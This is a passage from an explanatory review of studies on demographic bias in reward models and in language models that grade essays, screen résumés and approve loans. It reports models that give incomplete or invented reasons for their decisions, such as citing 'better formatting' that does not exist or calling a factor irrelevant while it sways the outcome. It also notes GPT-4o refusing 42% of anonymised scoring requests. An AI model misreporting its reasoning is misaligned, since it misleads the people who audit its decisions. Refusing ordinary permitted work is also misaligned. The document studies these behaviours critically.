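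Some results are harder to explain by image quality because they depend on the prompt. The reward model VQAScore ranked White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones, although a cleaner image should have an advantage under both. When reward models scored the same set of face portraits for different occupations, they tended to score male faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. A fixed difference in image quality can't explain this pattern, since the portraits didn't change. The models might still be responding to earrings or facial hair rather than to gender itself, but neither feature makes a portrait a better picture of someone in a given occupation.

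### Whose opinions score highest

A reward model can also favour a group's opinions without any information about who holds them. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 survey questions from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research polls of Americans. The models scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into shares:

share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

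These shares were then compared with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Overall closeness depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The shares were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education.

This surprising result may have more to do with how divided each group is than with what its members believe. Suppose a reward model scores a question's two answers 0.1 and 0, which the formula converts to shares of 52.5% and 47.5%. Group X is split 50–50, while 80% of group Y choose the first answer. The reward model's shares are much closer to group X's, although it scores group Y's majority answer higher. Training would push a language model towards that answer, and with only two answers GRPO would standardise the scores to +1 and −1 however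 small the gap. If the reward models' scores were often this close together, the groups with the most evenly divided opinions would rank highest. Elle could check this by ranking the groups again for an imaginary model that gives every answer the same score.

Even if the ranking reflects beliefs, it can't show where the models got them. They could come from the annotators' preferences or, as Christian and colleagues found for other values, from the language model the developers started with. Elle tried telling reward models which group to represent by adding descriptions such as "I was born as a female" to the prompts, but this did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions. Most of these results date from 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

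### Which differences reveal a criterion

These reward models give no reasons for their scores, so their stated criteria are the purposes developers give them, such as rewarding helpful answers or good images. In the prompt swaps and the added sentences, researchers changed only a statement of identity and the scores changed, which shows that the models also use criteria outside those purposes. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the score shifts in the prompt swaps can affect training only to the extent that they differ between those answers.

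The dialect tests also changed the text and moved the scores, but the criterion could be unnatural spelling instead of dialect. The image results that change with the prompt are good evidence of a criterion related to race or gender, but a fixed preference for pictures of White people could partly reflect other differences between the pictures. The opinion rankings are only correlations. The reward models received no information about the respondents, so a group's high rank can't show that its identity affected any score.

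## Feedback, grading and selection by language models

A language model that comments on an essay or screens a job application usually also writes its reasons, so researchers can check whether the person's group affects the outcome and whether the stated reasons mention that effect. The models in the following studies evaluated people's work or applications, not answers for training another model. Most of the tests are again swaps, which change only the information about the person.

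### Comments on the same essay

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American middle-school students, half about compulsory community service and half about a landform on Mars. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two Llama models to act as an English teacher and write comments that would best address the student's needs. They then repeated the request with the same essays, adding a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American".

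For each description, they looked for words that were significantly more common in its comments than in those for a contrasting description, or for no description at all. They kept the 20 strongest words that more than one model shared. Some of the differences were:

| Student described as | Compared with | More common words | Less common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear |
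| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English | evidence, argument, counterargument |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, respectful | claim, data, contradict |
| English language learner | No description | spelling, tense, mistake | evidence, reasoning, counterargument |
| Having a learning disability | No description | easier, shorter, great | reasoning, analysis, argument |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, interesting, love | structure, academic, nuanced |

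Some comments openly used the description of the student. GPT-3.5 suggested that one student write about how community service empowers "young Black leaders", and told another that it benefits "girls like us". GPT-4o advised an Asian student to capitalise "I" as a sign of self-respect.

Tan and colleagues calculated what share of the words in the comments came from each list. Describing the student as Black raised the "Black" list's share from 1.0% to 2.9%, and describing the student as an English learner raised the English-learner list's share from 4.9% to 8.7%. These increases were almost guaranteed, because the researchers had chosen the words for being more common in the same comments. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from comments on half of the essays and measuring the shares in comments on the other half.

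In a separate, more informative test, the researchers replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, and applied the existing word lists to the new comments. Black-associated names still raised the share of words from the "Black" list, but names had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

Giving students different comments can be fair. The prompt asked the models to address the student's needs, and a teacher might well give an English learner more help with grammar. Using race to judge what a student needs is harder to defend when the model can read the essay. Tan and colleagues don't object to all adaptation, but they want the makers of feedback tools to disclose how their models adapt.

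It is also hard to say whether the bias helps or harms the students it affects. Several of the described groups got more praise and less criticism, which looks like favourable treatment but might leave them with less to learn from. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that human teachers also overpraise minority students and withhold criticism from them, partly for fear of seeming racist. The new study didn't measure any effect on learning, because no students took part and nobody revised an essay. The models didn't give grades either, so the study can't show whether the same essay would get a different mark.

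The description of the student influences which of many possible correct comments the model makes. This is visible only when someone compares comments across descriptions. Checking the comments against the essay wouldn't reveal it, because a comment about an uncapitalised "I" is correct whatever the student's race.

### Searching for unmentioned factors

Tan and colleagues had to choose the descriptions in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but seldom appear in its reasoning. They applied it to three tasks: choosing whom to interview from 1,336 résumés, approving 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and admitting 1,500 synthetic university applicants. In each task, the model reasons in writing and then makes a yes-or-no decision. The search has five steps:

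1. OpenAI's o3 reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes factors that might sway a biased reader.
2. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less. GPT-5.2 rejects factors whose edits change too much else.
3. The model under test judges the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of a sample of its responses, the search drops that factor.
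4. The model judges both versions of about 200 applications. The search drops the factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.
5. A statistical test checks whether the changed decisions favour one version. The search repeats steps 4 and 5 with more applications until the factor passes, has almost no chance of passing, or has used all the applications.

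The quality check in step 2 removed 42% of the distinct factors that o3 proposed. The search can still miss influences that o3 didn't propose.

### How McNemar's test works

Suppose a model judges 2,500 loan applications twice, once with a sentence giving the applicant a minority religion and once with a sentence giving a majority religion. It approves 220 of them only with the minority religion and 128 only with the majority religion. The other 2,152 get the same decision both times. The difference in approval rates is

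(220 − 128) / 2,500 = 3.7 percentage points

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 348 decisions that changed. If religion had no influence, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the actual imbalance with the typical imbalance from 348 tosses:

z = (220 − 128) / √(220 + 128) = 92 / 18.7 = 4.9

A z this far from zero would occur by chance about once in a million tries. The counts are made up, but Arcuschin and colleagues report the same difference and nearly the same probability for Claude Sonnet 4.

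This test deals with a problem in the label-swap studies, which didn't report how often a judge changes its verdict on an unchanged prompt. The models here ran at temperature 0.7, so some decisions would have changed anyway. These random changes tend to cancel in the formula's numerator but add up in its denominator, which makes significance harder to reach. Real effects in opposite directions can also cancel, as they can with label swaps.

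The search also has to correct for the number of factors it tests. If it tested 90 factors with no influence, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would be 99% likely to report at least one. The researchers therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors. For Claude's loan decisions, there were 84 factors left to test, so each needed a p-value below 0.0006, or a z of about 3.4. Because the search checks the results several times as data accumulate, it requires stronger evidence at the earlier checks. With 60% of the applications in, a factor would need a z of about 4.4.

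The correction limits the chance of any false finding to 5% for each model on each task. Across all 21 runs (seven models on three tasks), up to about one run could therefore be expected to contain a false finding.

### What the search found

The search reported 52 effects, with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. These are some of the larger ones:

| Task | Model | Favoured version | Difference (points) |
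|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Fluent English | 4.8 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding name | 5.8 |

The other models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and all seven date from 2025. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women and five favoured Black candidates or names associated with them. Across all three tasks, excluding Grok, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. The 43 effects aren't independent, because the search often tested the same preference in several ways. For instance, GPT-4.1's three gender effects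 in hiring came from three similar tests.

One pair of loan applications described a janitor with an income of $156,564. Claude rejected the version that called him Caucasian, partly because the income seemed too high for the job and might be fraudulent. It approved the version that called him African American and described the income as strong. Either response might satisfy someone who saw only one application, much as participants in the police-chief experiments could justify their choice by adjusting the criteria. Claude might also have changed its mind on a second reading of the same application, so the proof that ethnicity affected its decisions comes from the totals across all pairs rather than from this one.

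Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs in which its decision changed, and ethnicity in 1.7%. These rates include pairs that changed by chance, where there was no influence to report. In the invented example, 12.4% would be 43 of the 348 changed pairs. If all 43 were among the 92 extra pairs that changed in one direction rather than the other, Claude would have cited religion in 47% of the pairs where religion affected the decision.

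This objection is a weak defense of the explanations that omitted ethnicity. The published figures imply that about 150 decisions changed, with an imbalance of about 89, and that only two or three explanations mentioned ethnicity. Even if all of those mentions fell among the 89, the rate would be about 3%. As in the earlier dispute over unmentioned hints, the explanations were incomplete, but the reasons Claude did give may still have influenced its decisions.

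### Whether the edits isolated the factor

The gender result is the best supported because the search tested it in both directions. Some tests treated the male version as having "more" of the factor, others treated the female version that way, and the models favoured women in both.

A separate experiment with Gemma 3 12B shows why this check is important. Arcuschin and colleagues generated new edits three times for each of nine hiring factors. The search had reported four of these factors as biases and five as having no significant effect. All 27 results favoured the version with more of the factor, by an average of 2.0 points for the five "non-significant" factors and 1.6 for the four reported ones. Some of the five could be real advantages, such as willingness to relocate, but Gemma may also slightly prefer whichever version the editor tried to strengthen.

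This explanation could account for the race effects in hiring, because every reported test treated the Black version as the one with more of the factor. Two of the abandoned tests the paper describes used the opposite direction, comparing European names with non-European ones, and found differences of only 1.3 points in favor of the European names and 0.4 points against them. The results for loans and admissions are stronger evidence because they include effects from tests in both directions.

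The preference for Spanish speakers has a different problem, since Spanish is a skill. Some edits also added experience of translating documents, which an employer might reasonably value. To test whether other languages had the same effect, the researchers tried Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four models, with 200 résumés each. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed them by −2.5 to 2.0 points and Mandarin by 0 to 5.5. The researchers suggest that an ethnic association explains part of the Spanish effect, but no language passed the full test, and the four models didn't include QwQ-32B, which showed the original effect.

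All 52 effects passed a stricter test, but only 35 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This discrepancy is probably harmless, because the formula for the intervals treats the two versions as if they came from separate groups of applicants and so loses the precision gained by comparing each application with itself. For Claude's preference about religion, the published interval is 0.4 to 7.0 points, while a paired interval for the invented counts would be 2.2 to 5.1.

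### How many factors the models cited

Most of the factors never reached a final result. For the six models other than Grok, the published breakdown covers 1,926 combinations of a factor and a model:

| What happened | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped because the model often cited the factor on the original applications | 875 | 45% |
| Dropped because the model often cited it when the decision changed | 679 | 35% |
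| No significant effect | 323 | 17% |
| Reported as influential and rarely cited | 49 | 3% |

The search never tested whether the first 875 influenced decisions. A model might cite an applicant's work experience in every response even if that experience never changed a decision.

The paper is inconsistent about the next 679. According to the method description, the search drops them before the statistical test, but according to several table captions, they are significant. The filtering records show that the search dropped 667 of them at the first stage, when it had results for only about 200 applications. The early-stopping rule required a z of at least 8 at that point, so few of them can have passed the corrected test. But some clearly affected decisions. Living near the job, for example, raised interview rates by 20 points, and the model cited it in every changed pair.

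We therefore can't calculate what share of real influences these models disclose. This undermines the paper's comparison between QwQ-32B, which has extra training in reasoning, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model but lacks that training. Arcuschin and colleagues report that both models cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected their loan decisions, and conclude that the reasoning training didn't make explanations more faithful. For QwQ-32B the figure is 96 out of 99, but 99 is the number of factors left after the first filter. The search dropped only 71 of the 96 for being cited, and the breakdown shows that the other 25 had no significant effect.

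The filter can also miss false denials, because the paper counts a factor as mentioned even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok often did this in loan decisions, noting an applicant's background and calling it irrelevant. If the background influenced the decision anyway, Grok's statement would be false, which is arguably worse than not mentioning it, but the search would discard the factor. The researchers call Grok the most transparent of the models. It does mention more than the others, but it may not describe its decisions more accurately.

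Moving the 30% limit slightly would reclassify few combinations, since only 8% of those with at least one changed decision had a mention rate between 20% and 40%. GPT-5-mini, which detected the mentions, agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 examples. In most of its errors, it detected a mention that wasn't there, which would make the search miss real cases.

The researchers also tested the search on biases they had planted in Gemma 3 27B. It found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. The method can work, but a preference that changes 3 decisions in 100 is much harder to find than these secret biases, because the researchers had instructed the model to always approve one group and always reject the other.

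### Résumés with a known ranking

None of this shows whether the models recognise merit. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with pairs of résumés. For each of 186 job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, then removed one to three of these or added one to three preferred ones. A model should always choose the résumé with more qualifications.

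Each equal pair contained two versions of one résumé, worded differently and with different signals of race and gender. The qualifications were the same, so the right response is to choose neither candidate. The signals were names, memberships or awards, such as an award from an association of professionals from a particular group.

Nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5, compared pairs of résumés and could choose either candidate or abstain. When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% to 93% of pairs, GPT-5 in 83% to 90%, and Llama 3.3 70B in 44% to 50%, depending on which model had written the résumés. When they differed by three, Claude reached 99%. Most errors were abstentions, so the models usually failed to distinguish the candidates rather than choosing the weaker one.

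The models often did worse when candidates were equally qualified. When awards or memberships revealed race and gender, the models chose White men over an equally qualified rival in 14% of pairs, compared with an average of 24% across Black men, Black women and White women. When the models had to choose someone, they picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

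The award signals may exaggerate this. If the researchers used the same template for every group, some résumés listed an award from an association of White professionals, which a model could treat as odd or objectionable. A lower selection rate for those résumés would then partly reflect a reaction to the organisation. Names avoid this problem, and the models correctly abstained more often when only names revealed the candidates' groups.

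Castleman and colleagues also read some of the short justifications. Sometimes a model acknowledged that two candidates were equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting. A formatting difference that doesn't exist can't have caused the choice. Unlike an omission, this kind of error can be detected from a single decision by comparing the résumés.

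However, the false reason doesn't show what decided the choice. It could have been the candidates' race and gender, but it could also have been the rewording or the order of the résumés. The researchers don't say how often models gave such reasons, so this is evidence only that models sometimes invent them.

### Instructions to ignore the name

One remedy is to tell the model to disregard a candidate's group. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They converted 60 American résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with 12 male and 12 female names, all with the surname Sato. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare.

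The same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average with a female name. The gap was similar for jobs held mostly by men in Japan and jobs held mostly by women. It also appeared in scores for fit with Japanese workplace culture, even though men hold most of the country's management positions.

The researchers then told the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The gap fell by only 0.02 points, which wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.02). The instruction might have removed as much as about 40% of the gap, but it almost certainly didn't remove all of it. The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better.

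The prompt required the scores before the reasons, which may have made the instruction harder to follow because the models couldn't first reason in writing about setting the name aside. This order also means that the written reasons can't have produced the scores. The published analysis covers only the scores, so it is unknown whether the explanations ever mentioned gender.

Removing the name with software almost eliminated the gap, which was inevitable because the male and female prompts differed only in the name. A real résumé may still reveal gender through a hobby, a club or an award. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found bias from such clues in anonymised résumés.

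Removing the name made the prompts in each pair identical, so any difference in their scores reflected random variation. Scores differed in 17% of pairs, even at a temperature of 0. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name.

### How the wording of an audit changes its result

Models that respond to small changes in a résumé may also respond to small changes in the auditor's prompt. Castleman and colleagues repeated their test for software engineering jobs with two rewordings of their instructions, one written by a language model and one by a person, and checked that both kept the original meaning.

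| Model | Better candidate chosen: original | Reworded by model | Reworded by person | Equal candidates recognised: original | Reworded by model | Reworded by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 87% | 69% | 37% | 33% | 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 88% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 72% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 94% | 94% | 98% | 88% | 94% |

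Castleman and colleagues conclude that the results are similar across prompts. This holds for the averages, which changed by 7 points or less with the human rewording, but not for every model. With the original prompt, Gemma was one of the best models at choosing the stronger candidate and one of the worst at recognising equal ones. With the human rewording, it became one of the worst at choosing the stronger candidate and moved up to the middle of the range at recognising equal ones. The new wording evidently made Gemma abstain more often, which improved its results on equal pairs but worsened them on unequal ones.

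An auditor who required models to recognise 80% of equal pairs would fail Claude with one wording and pass it with the other two. These figures measure accuracy, but wording can also change the gaps between groups. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite work by Gao and Kreiss in which minor changes to a prompt often shifted gender bias and sometimes reversed it.

The results also depend on which edits are tested. Arcuschin and colleagues ran their whole search five times on Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions. A gender effect appeared in all five runs, a preference for fluent English in four, and a preference for minority applicants in only two. No preference reversed direction between runs. An effect that is missing from one run may therefore still exist, while an effect that does appear seems less likely to reverse in another run.

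### Why the directions differ

Most of the hiring results here favour women and minorities, whereas ServiCo's managers gave women and African-American employees slightly smaller raises. In a 2004 field experiment, American employers called back applicants with White-sounding names about 50% more often than those with Black-sounding names. The reward models in the previous section favoured different groups in different tests.

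Part of the explanation is that each kind of test assigns the identity to a different person: the user asking a question, the adviser answering it, or the job candidate the model is choosing. A preference in one of these roles doesn't have to appear in the others.

The job can matter too. Castleman and colleagues found that the advantage of women and Black candidates shrank or reversed for a sales job that required German. The automated search also reports only effects that the models seldom mention. If models mentioned a group more or less often when they favoured it, the reported effects would misrepresent the overall direction of the bias.

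All three hiring studies suggest that safety training has overcorrected for older biases against women and minorities. This is plausible, because the bias runs in the same direction in models from different companies, but none of the studies tested it, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. In the feedback study, the models were gentler with several of the groups that such training is meant to protect, which hints at a similar tendency. But the gentler criticism could also come from the habits of human teachers in the models' training data, and it may not benefit the student.

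### From simulated decisions to systems in use

In all four of these studies, the researchers wrote their own prompts and the model made the decision alone. None tested a product that a school, bank or employer was using. The studies show that a model can respond to a person's group, which is enough to refute a claim that it considers only merit, but they don't measure how many people this affects.

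In real use, the text given to a model may contain weaker signals of a person's background. Many of the loan applications included a sentence stating the applicant's ethnicity or religion, which a bank's form might not. A teacher may never type a student's race into a feedback tool, and names alone had smaller effects. But Tan and colleagues point out that schools increasingly connect such tools to student records, which can include race, disability and past results.

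The size of an effect also depends on how many cases are close. In the invented loan example, 14% of decisions changed between the two versions. If a bank received mostly clear-cut applications and only 2% of decisions could change, the same preference would produce a difference of about 0.5 percentage points instead of 3.7. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that a 3% effect would influence about 30 decisions per 1,000, but this assumes that close cases are as common among real applications as among the ones they tested.

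Realistic material can also reduce a model's accuracy. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés from Reddit, models chose the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average, mainly because they abstained more. An employer that has to fill an interview list may not let models abstain, and their choices could then depend more often on irrelevant details.

Auditing a system in use requires the company's prompts and ranking rules, a realistic pool of applicants, and a record of what recruiters did with the recommendations. Outsiders can sometimes test a product without all of these. Castleman and colleagues cite, for example, an external fairness evaluation of LinkedIn's recruiting search. They also present their method as a way to carry out the audits of automated hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144. An employer could run it on its own job descriptions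 and prompt, and rerun it whenever the descriptions, prompt or model change.
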